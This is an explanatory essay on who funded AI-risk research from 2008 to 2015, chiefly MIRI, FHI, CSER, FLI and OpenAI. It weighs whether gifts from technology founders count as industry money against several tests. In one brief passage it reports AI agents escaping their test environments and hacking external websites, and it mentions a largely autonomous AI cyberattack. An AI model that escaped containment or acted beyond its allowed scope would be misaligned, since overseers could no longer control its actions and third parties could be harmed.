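# Does money from technology founders count as industry involvement? The early funding of AI-risk research

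## What is disputed about the early money

AI-risk work is research and advocacy on the danger that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Between 2008 and 2015, a handful of nonprofits and university centres did most of this work, and people who had made fortunes in technology funded much of it. Some of those donors also held shares in AI companies. Their gifts matter again a decade later because critics accuse the AI industry of using talk of extinction for its own ends, and the usual reply is that people were already discussing the danger before the industry existed.

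The accusers disagree about which side the donors are on. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) of AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that monitors automated decision-making, blames the AI companies. He says the heads of several US cigarette firms met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to respond to the science on smoking by calling for more research, a tactic other industries copied. He argues that AI companies instead talk up a future catastrophe so that harms people can already document, such as discrimination and deepfakes, look small by comparison, and only the makers of AI systems seem fit to control them.

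Kayser-Bril's evidence is a sequence of events. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, executives including Elon Musk called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them then stopped work. In September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the words of a second open letter, which the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and moments later praised the American companies' voluntary rules. A few months after that, she pushed to weaken much of the Act. These events are consistent with a strategy, but they are equally consistent with von der Leyen believing the letter and wanting a lighter Act for other reasons. Kayser-Bril doubts that anyone planned it in a secret meeting. He thinks it more likely that the executives saw how well the story worked and pushed ahead with it.

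Five months earlier David Sacks, then Donald Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had described a plot in the other direction. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported his claim that a “Doomer Industrial Complex” of rich donors had spent $1 billion on turning Americans against AI. Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who maps the groups that warn of AI catastrophe. She traces much of their money to a small circle that includes Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer. As evidence that the spending had changed opinion, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. This is weak evidence, because the two countries differ in many ways besides philanthropy. His claim that the spending worked also fits poorly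 with a finding by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports the group's finding that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its worries about AI, below lost jobs and damage to human relationships.

Kayser-Bril thinks the warnings protect AI companies and Sacks thinks they hurt them, but their accounts involve some of the same people. Musk is the only early donor Kayser-Bril names. Weiss-Blatt writes in her year-end review for Techdirt, *2023*, that Musk supplied nearly 90% of the funds of the nonprofit behind the March letter, though she gives no year for the figure. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a longer AlgorithmWatch position paper, lists Moskovitz's grant-making organisation among the influential bodies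 in AI policy. Some accusers make both charges. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes political committees, with money from Meta, OpenAI and technology figures close to Trump, that accuse “doomers” of impeding American progress and of promoting rules that will favour Anthropic, in which Moskovitz and Tallinn invested early.

### Donors and recipients

Four organisations recur in the dispute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a US nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. It was called the Singularity Institute until 2013, and in these years it did theoretical work on how to prevent a machine smarter than people from doing harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study threats to humanity as a whole. The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Tallinn started the Centre for the Study of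 Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in the UK in 2012. Tallinn was also one of the five founders of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the US nonprofit that published the March 2023 letter.

Tallinn helped to found two of the bodies he supported. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the first outside investor in Facebook, backed MIRI in its early years. Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, gave to FLI in 2015 and helped to start OpenAI at the end of that year. Moskovitz, who came to AI risk only at the end of the period, gives with his wife, Cari Tuna, through the foundation Good Ventures and through Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Thiel, Tallinn and Musk were also linked to the industry through shares in DeepMind, an AI company that Demis Hassabis and two partners founded in London in 2010 and that Google bought in January 2014.

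### How critics say the industry benefits

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, a reply from the autumn of 2026, distinguishes three versions of the charge against AI companies. The first is regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its own regulation to serve itself instead of the public. The second is hype, in which the claim that a product could kill everyone implies that it is good enough for office work. The third is distraction, in which each column about extinction leaves less room for coverage of plagiarism or water use.

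The hype and distraction versions of the argument were already in print in June 2023. In The Atlantic's *AI Doomerism Is a Decoy* (2023), the linguist Emily Bender argued that extinction talk makes the product seem more powerful, and Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, called it a ghost story that hijacks attention from what regulation needs to solve. According to Lovely's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, critics on the left popularized the argument, and the Republican politicians Ted Cruz and JD Vance later took up variants of it.

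In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) try to reconcile the camps, and they give the fullest list of ways a company could gain from warnings about AI. They describe how frightened regulators turn to the executives who claim to understand the danger, which lets a small group of companies dominate the discussion of rules. Burdensome rules then hold back competitors and lock in the advantages of large firms. Companies can also call for regulation in general while favouring rules that don't cover their present products, and so put off questions about copyright and surveillance. The warnings also help with recruitment and investment, because work on a world-changing technology sounds important. Bristow and colleagues point out that academics and campaigners can promote corporate interests without meaning to. If that is right, a researcher at MIRI or FHI could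 have served the industry without taking instruction from anyone.

Loi and colleagues also argue that longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions now, directs concern to a risk that costs companies nothing today. On their account, profits are safe if AI stays controllable and no longer matter if it doesn't. This argument holds only as long as nobody acts on the concern. A mandatory pause would cost the leading companies a great deal, and Yudkowsky, whose organisation took much of the early money, has asked governments to shut down all large training runs.

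Specific accusations of capture mostly concern Anthropic. After the company published findings on a cyberattack that AI had carried out with little human oversight, a US senator called for tougher rules. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reports that Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to obtain regulation that would shut out open models. Meta released open models itself, so LeCun's employer also had a stake. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion seventeen days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on existential risks. The timing proves little, because investors usually negotiate rounds of that size well in advance.

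By September 2026, Anthropic's and OpenAI's calls for outside testing had drawn the same suspicion. Experts told the Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), that the companies appeared to be setting the terms of their own oversight shortly before they sold shares to the public. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI replied that it had just paused training its most advanced models.

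### The argument from dates

The common reply is that people worried about AI risk before today's leading AI companies existed. Katja Grace, a researcher who co-founded the forecasting project AI Impacts, made this argument in 2026 in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet. In 2008 she tried to contact Yudkowsky to ask why worrying about AI was a good use of a life. The next year she went to stay with people who worried about AI, and counted about twenty of them in the southern Bay Area, with many more commenting on the relevant blogs. By 2011 she hoped to work at FHI. She spent a semester at MIRI in 2013 and joined it properly in 2014, when most people around her thought the danger was at least a decade away. Her chronology lists OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021.

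Astral Codex Ten applies the same reasoning to the executives. Amodei was debating the risk with Yudkowsky in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI. Musk warned in 2014 that AI researchers were “summoning the demon”, before he had any business ventures in AI.

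The early history refutes the claim that company heads invented AI risk to sell products, because the idea had followers, a conference and at least two institutions before DeepMind existed. But the field and the first of the modern labs grew up side by side for most of the years from 2008 to 2015. Grace writes that she had been near the middle of the field since 2009, before any of the prominent AI companies, and her own list dates DeepMind to 2010. The statement about Musk depends on what counts as a business venture, since he had owned DeepMind shares before Google bought the company in January 2014. Altman's lead was only ten months. He may have started a company because he was worried, but he may also have already been thinking about starting it.

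Above all, the dates do not show who funded the early work or what interest the funders had in it. An idea can be older than an industry and still have grown because of people who later owned that industry. Salon made roughly this argument in 2024.

According to Salon (2024), some people who feared catastrophe helped found the AI companies, and others "provided crucial early funding" for them.

The early gifts from technology founders can be read as industry money, because the donors stood to gain from AI companies, or as private philanthropy, made from personal conviction and not on behalf of any company. The same dispute has arisen over Moskovitz's later money. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, a partisan opinion column, finds it suspicious that an early backer of Anthropic also helps to fund a centre for AI journalism. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s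 AI safety watchdog conflicted* quotes Moskovitz's answer that his Anthropic shares are held entirely in his foundation and bring him “no personal benefit”.

Some readers accepted the chronology in full but still raised objections in the comments under Grace's post. One agreed that nobody invented AI risk as hype but could not rule out that companies now use it that way. Another argued that few chief executives would talk about AI risk if doing so were purely bad for business, yet the leaders of the three big labs all do. This reader allowed for a selection effect, since people who expect AI to be enormous are more likely to found AI companies, and accepted that an idea can be both true and convenient. Lovely looks at a wider group and finds that the typical head of a large technology company promises vast benefits and manageable risks. Both observations may be correct, since a lab raising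 money on the promise of superintelligence has different needs from a company that sells phones or advertising, though neither bears directly on a gift made in 2010.

### Three separate questions

In much of the dispute, people conflate three questions: whether a gift was industry money, whether it changed what people researched or said, and whether the claims about risk are true.

Whether a gift was industry money depends on the accounts, shareholdings and duties involved, and on how one defines the industry. Weiss-Blatt's tallies do not settle the question for the early years. Her Techdirt count of half a billion dollars begins in 2014 and consists mainly of Open Philanthropy grants, so it leaves out most of the period when Thiel and Tallinn were among the few large donors.

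Judging influence requires different evidence: what the recipients were doing before the money came, what they did afterwards, and what they would have done without it. A private donor with strong convictions can redirect a whole field, especially one with about twenty people in its main local community, while a company can fund work without interfering in it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who criticises the company's safety practices, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that safety advocates do not raise the alarm in order to help the labs, but that many risk being "too cozy" with them and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much. If he is right, the money could have made recipients less willing to propose such measures even if the personal reading is true of every donor.

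Whether the risk claims are true depends on facts about AI. A bank record showing that a company had paid MIRI in 2011 would be a reason to check MIRI's arguments more carefully, but it would not make any of them false. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls the existential-risk thesis mainly an ideological distraction from concentrated corporate power. It also argues that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement or intractable lethal misalignment by 2025. This second argument bears on whether the claims are true, and newer evidence can weaken it. The Los Angeles Times reports that in 2026 agents from leading labs escaped their test environments and hacked into external websites. That is well short of lethal, but it does concern control. Expert opinion is also relevant, within limits. In the survey that Grace led in 2016, the median AI researcher gave a 5% probability to an extremely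 bad outcome such as human extinction. Loi and colleagues object that such figures are personal judgements about something without precedent, not measured frequencies.

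## Who paid for AI-risk work from 2008 to 2015, and how much

Nobody kept accounts for AI-risk work as a whole from 2008 to 2015, so a total has to be pieced together from tax returns, fundraising posts, donor lists and university announcements, which count different things over different periods. The closest thing to an existing total is AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post by Seb Farquhar that first appeared on the blog of the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity. It covers only 2014 and 2015 from this period, and readers can easily mistake it for evidence about donors.

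### Farquhar's estimate for 2014 and 2015

Farquhar added up the budgets of organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines, and got $1.75 million for 2014 and $3.28 million for 2015. For 2014, he put MIRI's spending at $0.95 million, FHI's at $0.80 million and companies' at zero. In 2015, MIRI's spending rose to $1.65 million, FHI's stayed the same, and a new AI strategy centre at FHI added $0.13 million. Farquhar classed the remaining $0.70 million as industry spending: $0.40 million at DeepMind, $0.15 million at Google Brain, Google's other main AI research group, and $0.15 million at OpenAI.

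Farquhar sorted the money by who employed the researchers, so a MIRI researcher's salary counts as nonprofit spending even if it came from a Thiel gift. The zero for industry in 2014 means that Farquhar attributed no spending to company safety researchers that year. It doesn't prove that industry had no part in the field, because it doesn't show who gave to MIRI and FHI. The $0.70 million for 2015 is what three AI developers spent on their own researchers, and it excludes any gifts they made to others. One of the three, OpenAI, was a nonprofit at the time, although Farquhar counted it as industry.

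The industry figures are also guesses. Farquhar asked some of the researchers, and people outside the companies, how much time was going into safety, then multiplied by about $300,000 per researcher to cover salary, overheads and computing. Google Brain's $0.15 million represents half a full-time researcher, and DeepMind's $0.40 million represents one and a third. The OpenAI figure, which also represents half a researcher-year, is hard to believe. OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015, so it would have needed about nine people working only on safety to reach that figure by the end of the year. Without OpenAI, the 2015 total falls to $3.13 million.

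The figure for FHI comes from a conversation, not from accounts. MIRI's figures are much more reliable. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a summary of MIRI's yearly filings with the US tax authority (Form 990), lists expenses of $947,787 for 2014 and $1,652,563 for 2015, which agree with Farquhar's numbers.

Farquhar also tried to count money in the year the work happened rather than the year a donor announced the gift. He assumed that researchers with grants from FLI spent nothing in 2015, 37% of their money in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. As a result, Musk's $10 million gift to FLI, the largest to any AI-risk body in these years, hardly shows in the 2015 total. This is a sensible way to measure research activity, but someone who wants to know who the donors were needs the date and size of each gift.

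He included projects that described themselves as AI safety or that people in the field pointed out to him, and excluded ordinary computer science on verification and control, even if it might turn out to be useful. His figures don't list CSER separately. He included the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a training charity that grew out of MIRI, only from 2016 on. CFAR spent $920,000 in 2015, which would have raised his total for that year by more than a quarter.

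### MIRI's income

MIRI left the best records of any early recipient. According to ProPublica, it received just under $6.6 million in contributions from 2010 to 2015: $756,002 in 2010, $664,211 in 2011, $1,006,055 in 2012, $1,329,419 in 2013, $1,237,556 in 2014 and $1,584,114 in 2015. Until 2012 it also had substantial income from the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on the future of technology. The conference accounts for most or all of the $736,000 in service revenue on MIRI's tax returns for 2010 to 2012.

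The returns give totals, but a US public charity can normally keep its donors' names out of the public copy, so the names have to come from MIRI itself. MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) has the only complete breakdown by donor for any year of the period. It covers March 2013 to the end of February 2014, because gifts to the winter fundraiser kept arriving until then. The figures are approximate and add up to $1,659,000.

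Jed McCaleb, who developed the Ripple and Stellar payment systems, gave $525,000 of that, or just under a third. Thiel gave $250,000 (15%) and Tallinn $100,000 (6%). Other individuals, together with employers who matched their gifts, gave $690,000 (about 42%). The remainder was $89,000 in kind from a firm called Investling and about $5,000 from schemes such as a charity credit card, with nothing from grant-making bodies.

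In the one year with a full breakdown, the biggest donor was McCaleb, a founder whom critics of early AI-risk money seldom mention. His gift was also the hardest to value, because he gave XRP, the currency of the Ripple system. Its market value was $525,000 on the day he gave it. By late March 2014 MIRI had sold about a quarter of its XRP for roughly $227,000, and at that rate the whole gift would have brought in about $900,000. But the price varied a lot, and MIRI said only that it might well end up with $525,000 or more.

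For the other years, only lifetime totals are available. The April 2026 version of MIRI's *Top Contributors* credits the Thiel Foundation with $1,627,000 and Tallinn with $1,631,447. Although these totals are nearly equal, Thiel gave more in the early years. A 2024 copy of the same list credited Tallinn with $1,085,447, so about $546,000 of his total was added after that. Thiel's total probably stopped growing long ago, since Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* gives 2015 as apparently the last year in which he funded such work.

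The largest entry on the 2026 list, Open Philanthropy's $15.9 million, is even more misleading because all of it came after 2015. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records a first grant of $500,000 in 2016. Two other large entries, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, distributed money from Tallinn, but only from 2017 onwards.

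Going by the lists, the two best-known donors supplied at most 41% of MIRI's contributions from 2010 to 2015. That figure counts all of the Thiel Foundation's $1,627,000, and all of the $1,085,447 that MIRI credited to Tallinn in 2024, as if it had arrived in those six years. The real share must be lower, since Thiel was giving by 2006 and Tallinn's total runs to 2024. The calculation assumes that the foundation's entry covers everything Thiel gave. That seems likely, because MIRI names Thiel himself in its 2013 review and only his foundation in the contributor list, but it isn't certain.

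Thiel probably mattered more before 2010. He put up $100,000 to match other people's gifts in the winter of 2005–06, according to Timelines Wiki. *SIAI* (2011), which a prospective donor posted on the forum LessWrong, examines the institute's tax returns up to 2009. It reports that three people together gave $323,000 in 2007: Thiel $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. The prospective donor found that Thiel and a few others supplied most of the revenue, having expected a broad base of small donations.

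If the foundation's lifetime total includes Thiel's gifts of 2006 and 2007, about $1.4 million remains for 2008 to 2015, an average of $175,000 a year. That was a lot of money from one person for MIRI, which took in between $660,000 and $1.6 million a year. It was a small part of Thiel's own giving. ProPublica's *The Thiel Foundation* shows charitable disbursements of $45.2 million from 2011 to 2015, so MIRI cannot have received more than about 4% of that.

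The evidence for Tallinn's early gifts comes mainly from matching drives. He and Edwin Evans, co-founder of Linc Global, offered to match up to $125,000 between December 2010 and January 2011. In MIRI's *2014 summer matching challenge* (2014), the two of them and Richard Schwall, who ran his own small charity, put up $200,000. MIRI did not say how much each man contributed, so neither sum can be attributed wholly to Tallinn. Evans chaired MIRI's board in 2014, which gave him more formal authority over the organisation than Thiel or Tallinn had.

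By 2015 many more people were giving. Soares (2015), then MIRI's executive director, reported that its summer drive that year raised $631,957 from 263 donors. That was 40% of the year's contributions. Donors gave about $2,400 on average, but the amounts varied widely because MIRI ran no matching scheme that summer and the large donors who usually funded one gave to the drive directly. When MIRI asked people who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first come across it, 21 of about 35 named Yudkowsky's posts on two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Another four had found it through his Harry Potter fan fiction.

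Companies also gave MIRI money in these years, in small amounts that are easy to miss. Some employers matched their staff's donations, and MIRI included those sums in the $690,000 from individuals without saying how large they were. MIRI reported no grants for 2013, but that figure leaves out Google Grants, free advertising that Google offers to nonprofits in general. Quixey, a start-up that built a search engine for apps, appears on the contributor list with $15,000 and no date. The Summit also began to take sponsors in 2008. None of this suggests that any company had a plan for MIRI.

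### FHI and CSER

Funding for the two British centres, FHI and CSER, is harder to trace. A university institute files no Form 990, and its income is included in the accounts of the whole university. The names of the centres' main funders are public, but there is no public yearly breakdown like MIRI's for 2013.

FHI began inside a school at Oxford that James Martin had endowed in 2005. Martin made his fortune writing and consulting about computing, so he too was a technology donor of a kind, though he was from an older generation than Thiel and had no AI laboratory. The insurer Amlin paid for an FHI programme on what happens when many insurers rely on the same risk models and those models fail. Amlin was clearly a company funding an institute that worked on AI risk, but the research it paid for had little to do with AI. FHI also won money from the European Research Council, which distributes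 public funds on the advice of academic reviewers.

Tallinn, one of CSER's founders, provided its seed funding. In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity funded by a soap manufacturer's fortune, awarded £10 million for a new Centre for the Future of Intelligence, led by Cambridge with Oxford among its partners. The grant was made within the period but paid for no AI-risk work during it, because the centre did not open until 2016, and it studied the effects of AI in general.

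### FLI, Stanford and OpenAI

The sums grew in January 2015, when Musk announced his $10 million for FLI. Open Philanthropy lists a grant to FLI for “Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction”, and Soares says Open Philanthropy added $1.2 million to the programme. FLI mostly used this money for a grant competition rather than for its own staff. In July it awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, many of them at universities whose researchers had never worked on AI risk.

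Musk's gift was one and a half times the total contributions MIRI received from 2010 to 2015, and about twice what Farquhar estimates the whole field spent in 2014 and 2015 combined. Counting gifts by the date they were announced therefore makes him the dominant donor of the period, though he accounts for very little of the money spent during it.

A month before Musk's announcement, Stanford launched the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100. Eric Horvitz, a senior researcher at Microsoft, and his wife Mary funded it with a gift of undisclosed size. The study was to report every few years for a century on how AI affects people's lives. Loss of control over advanced systems was one of many proposed topics, which also included law, the economy and privacy.

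The largest sum by far came in the last month of the period. When OpenAI announced itself as a nonprofit in December 2015, it said that its backers had committed $1 billion, and it named nine of them:

- Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of its founders
- Elon Musk, also a founder
- Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn
- Jessica Livingston, co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator
- Peter Thiel
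- Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business
- Infosys, an Indian IT services company
- YC Research, a nonprofit that Y Combinator had set up

Two of the nine backers were companies, and no other large commitment of the period openly included companies. OpenAI did not say how much each backer had promised. Most of the money was meant for building AI rather than for AI-risk work.

The table lists the main gifts and pledges that can be dated to the period. It leaves out money that one recipient passed on to another. Entries marked 2013–14 fall between March 2013 and February 2014.

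| Donor | Recipient | Date | Sum | Type of payer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans | MIRI | December 2010 to January 2011 | up to $125,000, as a match | individuals |
| Jed McCaleb | MIRI | 2013–14 | $525,000 in XRP | individual |
| Peter Thiel | MIRI | 2013–14 | $250,000 | individual or his foundation |
| Jaan Tallinn | MIRI | 2013–14 | $100,000 | individual |
| Investling | MIRI | 2013–14 | $89,000 in kind | company |
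| Other donors | MIRI | 2013–14 | $690,000 | individuals, with some employer matching |
| Tallinn, Evans and Richard Schwall | MIRI | summer 2014 | $200,000, as a match | individuals |
| Eric and Mary Horvitz | Stanford (AI100) | December 2014 | undisclosed | individuals |
| Elon Musk | FLI | January 2015 | $10 million | individual |
| Open Philanthropy | FLI | 2015 | $1.2 million | private grant-maker |
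| 263 donors | MIRI | summer 2015 | $631,957 | mainly individuals |
| Leverhulme Trust | Centre for the Future of Intelligence | December 2015 | £10 million | charitable trust |
| Nine named backers | OpenAI | December 2015 | $1 billion pledged | six individuals, two companies, one nonprofit |

### How totals go wrong

Adding up the fourth column would be misleading, because the OpenAI pledge alone would make up more than 97% of the total and most of it never arrived. OpenAI said at the time that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years. In March 2024, during its legal dispute with Musk, it said that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. That is roughly $135 million of the $1 billion pledged, raised over a much longer period than the one in question. A matching offer can also overstate what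 was given, though on a smaller scale, because the figure is what the donors will pay if enough other people give.

Money that passes through several organizations is easy to count more than once. Some of Musk's $10 million went from FLI to a strategic AI research centre at FHI, and some went to MIRI, whose researchers took part in four of FLI's grants and led two of them. The same dollar can appear as Musk's gift, as an FLI grant, and as income at FHI or MIRI. MIRI's contributor list also includes FLI, so adding that list to a list of Musk's gifts would count part of his money twice. Farquhar assigned the strategy centre to FHI alone to avoid double counting, but warned that he might have missed some cases.

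MIRI's contributor list names only people who gave $5,000 or more and agreed to appear, so it could omit large anonymous donors. But MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* separately lists everyone who has given at least $500,000, including those who withheld their names. The three anonymous donors on that list are all investors in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and the earliest gave in 2017. Unless the list is incomplete, no anonymous donor gave MIRI $500,000 or more between 2008 and 2015, though several smaller anonymous donors could have given that much together. There is no similar check for FHI or CSER.

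Most recipients also did other work, which further complicates the count. In 2012 MIRI was still running the Summit and was setting up CFAR, and it says that it cannot cleanly separate the CFAR money from the rest. Its tax returns allow a rough estimate of how much went to these other activities. MIRI's expenses fell from $1,314,099 in 2012 to $702,093 in 2013, after it had sold the Summit and CFAR had become a separate organisation. If its research cost about the same in both years, nearly half of the 2012 spending went on a conference and on teaching people to reason better. FHI studied pandemics, nuclear war and human enhancement as well as AI. For mixed organisations, Farquhar estimated what share of their projects concerned AI, and a different judgement about FHI would change his 2014 total by several hundred thousand dollars.

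The year a gift falls in can also depend on the source. MIRI's fundraising year ran from March to February, while its tax return covers the calendar year. This is one reason the 2013 return shows $1.33 million in contributions and the review of the same year shows $1.66 million. Revenue is a worse guide than contributions because it also includes asset sales and losses. The 2012 and 2013 returns include $698,000 from asset sales, at about the time MIRI sold the Summit to Singularity University, an education company. In 2014, a $129,000 loss on assets pushed revenue below contributions.

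### Years without good figures

No reliable total exists for the whole field in any year before 2014. Contributions to MIRI are on record from 2010, but each donor's share is known in full only for 2013–14. For 2010, 2011 and 2012, the only figures are MIRI's total for each year, one matching drive and donors' lifetime totals.

The funding data are weakest for 2008 and 2009. ProPublica has MIRI's tax returns for both years as scanned documents, without extracted figures. *SIAI* found that the institute ran a deficit in 2008, apparently because it was spending the previous year's surplus. Estimating its 2009 income from its bank balance is risky because a contractor stole $118,803 that year. FHI's funders in these years are known by name, but there is no usable breakdown of their funding. CSER and FLI did not yet exist.

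Some of the gaps in this record could still be filled. Unlike a public charity, a private foundation in the United States has to name its grant recipients in its tax return. ProPublica extracts only the totals for the Thiel Foundation, but it links to the full returns for the whole period, which should give the date and amount of each gift to MIRI. Tallinn's early gifts can't be traced this way because he gave in his own name.

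## Choosing a definition of industry involvement

Individuals gave most of the money that MIRI and FLI received between 2008 and 2015, and companies openly gave very little. That would settle the dispute if industry money meant only money from companies (the "payer test"), but critics often mean something wider. They may be thinking of who made the decision (the "mandate test"), what the donor owned (the "stake test"), or which people the donor knew and invested with (the "network test"). These labels are only for convenience, since the ideas have no standard names.

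### Four tests and their hard cases

Under the payer test, a gift is industry money only if a company paid it. The test takes little judgement to apply because a donor list or bank record shows who paid. People who disagree about AI will still classify most gifts the same way. The test also matches what people usually mean when they say that industry funded a piece of research.

A definition that counts only company money excludes gifts an owner makes from a private account. Suppose a founder owns 60% of an AI company and wants a research group to have $1 million. If the company makes the gift, she bears $600,000 of the cost and the other shareholders bear $400,000. If she makes it herself, she bears all of it. The group gets the same money for the same work, and the company's prospects change by the same amount, but only the company's gift counts as industry money. An owner who wanted to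 hide the company's interest would pay privately. The two gifts still differ, because the company's gift partly uses other shareholders' money, and somebody may have to explain to them why it was good for the business.

The payer test can also be too broad. Some employers matched their employees' gifts to MIRI. That money came from companies, but the employees chose where it went, and most employers that match gifts would have matched a gift to a food bank just as readily.

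The mandate test deals better with matched gifts. It counts a gift as industry money if the donor gave under a corporate mandate, regardless of whose account the money came from. A corporate mandate is an instruction, budget or duty under which a person gives on behalf of a company and answers to it for the result. The test therefore excludes a matched gift to a charity that an employee picked, but includes a personal cheque that an executive writes at the company's request. It also best fits the claim that AI companies adopted talk of extinction as a strategy, because someone in a company has to adopt a strategy.

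But a controlling owner needs no instruction from the company to donate, so there will be no memo or budget line to find. The lack of a mandate is therefore weakest as evidence about the people with the most power over a company, and much stronger as evidence about small investors. Someone with 2% of the shares and no board seat can't commit the company to anything, and the company can't make that person give to a charity.

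The stake test is meant to cover company owners who give their own money without instructions from the company. It counts a gift as industry money if the donor held stakes at the time in companies that the funded work could help or harm, with those stakes valued on the day of the gift. Applying it requires share registers and valuations, which are hard to get for private companies, but no evidence about what the donor was thinking.

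Without a threshold, though, this definition covers almost anyone with savings. An ordinary fund that tracks large American companies holds shares in Google, which has owned DeepMind since 2014. If Google made up 2% of such a fund, a teacher with $50,000 in it would indirectly own $1,000 of Google stock. Many of the 263 people who gave to MIRI's summer drive in 2015 probably held Google shares this way.

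The threshold could be based on several measures, which can give different answers. The donor's share of the company measures control, while the holding as a share of the donor's wealth is a rough guide to how much the donor would care about losing it. Another test is whether the gift could plausibly pay for itself. Leaving tax aside, a donor who gives an amount G and has holdings worth E gets the money back only if the funded work raises the value of those holdings by a fraction G/E. For a donor who gives $100,000 and has holdings of $200,000, the required rise is 50%, which rules out profit as a sensible motive. With holdings of $10 million, it is only 1%. For someone worth $1 billion, that $10 million is also just 1% of their wealth, so a threshold based on wealth might exclude a donor who would count as involved under the G/E test.

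Financial exposure also includes shares that the funded work could make less valuable. A shareholder who pays for a campaign to ban her own company's product is acting against her financial interest, and it would be strange to call her gift industry money. So anyone using the stake test has to guess whether the funded work would raise or lower the value of the shares. This is difficult for AI-risk work, because research that made AI systems more dependable would help the companies that sell them, while a pause in AI development would hurt those companies.

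Finally, the network test counts a gift as industry money if the donor belongs to the circle of founders and investors who own and run the industry. This test has some merit, because people in this circle hire each other, invest together and adopt each other's assumptions about which problems are important, and none of that leaves a payment to trace. If extinction became a respectable worry because rich technologists found it interesting, the other three tests could miss the whole process.

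The network test is too broad to exclude any rich technologist. It counts Thiel, Tallinn, Musk, Moskovitz and McCaleb, and would count anyone else who had made enough in technology to give MIRI $100,000. It makes no difference whether the donor held AI shares or had sold them all, or whether the gift helped AI companies or hurt them. In 2015, for example, the Rockefeller Family Fund, whose money goes back to Standard Oil, helped pay for journalism about what Exxon, one of Standard Oil's successors, had known about climate change. Applied to oil, the test would misleadingly class that funding as industry money. Requiring the donor to hold shares in an AI company or sit on its board would tighten the test but turn it into a version of the stake test or the mandate test.

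### Conflict of interest and proven bias

Medical researchers have argued about industry money for much longer than AI researchers have, and their rules mostly avoid the question of motive. In an influential account, *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), the political philosopher Dennis Thompson described a conflict of interest as "a set of conditions" that tends to give a secondary interest, such as money, too much influence over a professional's judgement about a primary one, such as a patient's health or a study's soundness (quoted in Spevick 2003, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*).

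A conflict of interest can exist before anybody has done anything wrong. A doctor who owns shares in a drug company has a conflict when she prescribes its drug, even if it is the right drug. On Thompson's account, the severity of a conflict depends on how likely the secondary interest is to affect the judgement and how much harm would follow, so assessing it doesn't require knowing the doctor's motives. Thompson doesn't treat industry money as tainted in itself, and in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (2009) he credits it with important therapeutic breakthroughs. The US National Academies apply the same idea of conflict to institutions as well as individuals, and describe the risk as financial interests unduly influencing judgement.

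A conflict of interest doesn't prove bias. Marcia Angell, who worked at the New England Journal of Medicine from 1979 to 2000, insists on this distinction even though she criticises researchers' ties to drug companies. The headline of Angell (2016) begins *We don’t know whether conflicts of interest influence researchers* and continues "we certainly know they might". Finding out whether they did requires examining the research itself, for instance by comparing the conclusions of industry-funded studies with those of similar studies without industry funding. Pharmacologists can do this because they have hundreds of drug trials. In 2010 only a handful of people worked on AI risk full time, and there was no comparable group of researchers on the same subject with entirely different funders.

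Thompson's account doesn't apply directly to donors either, because it concerns people whose job requires impartial judgement. A private donor may favour a cause for any reason, including a selfish one, unless the donor also sits on the charity's board and so owes it a duty. The researcher has the clearer conflict, because they should reach true conclusions but would also like the donor to give again. That conflict exists even if the donor has never owned shares in an AI company. The donor's holdings still matter because they may affect which conclusions the donor would like to hear.

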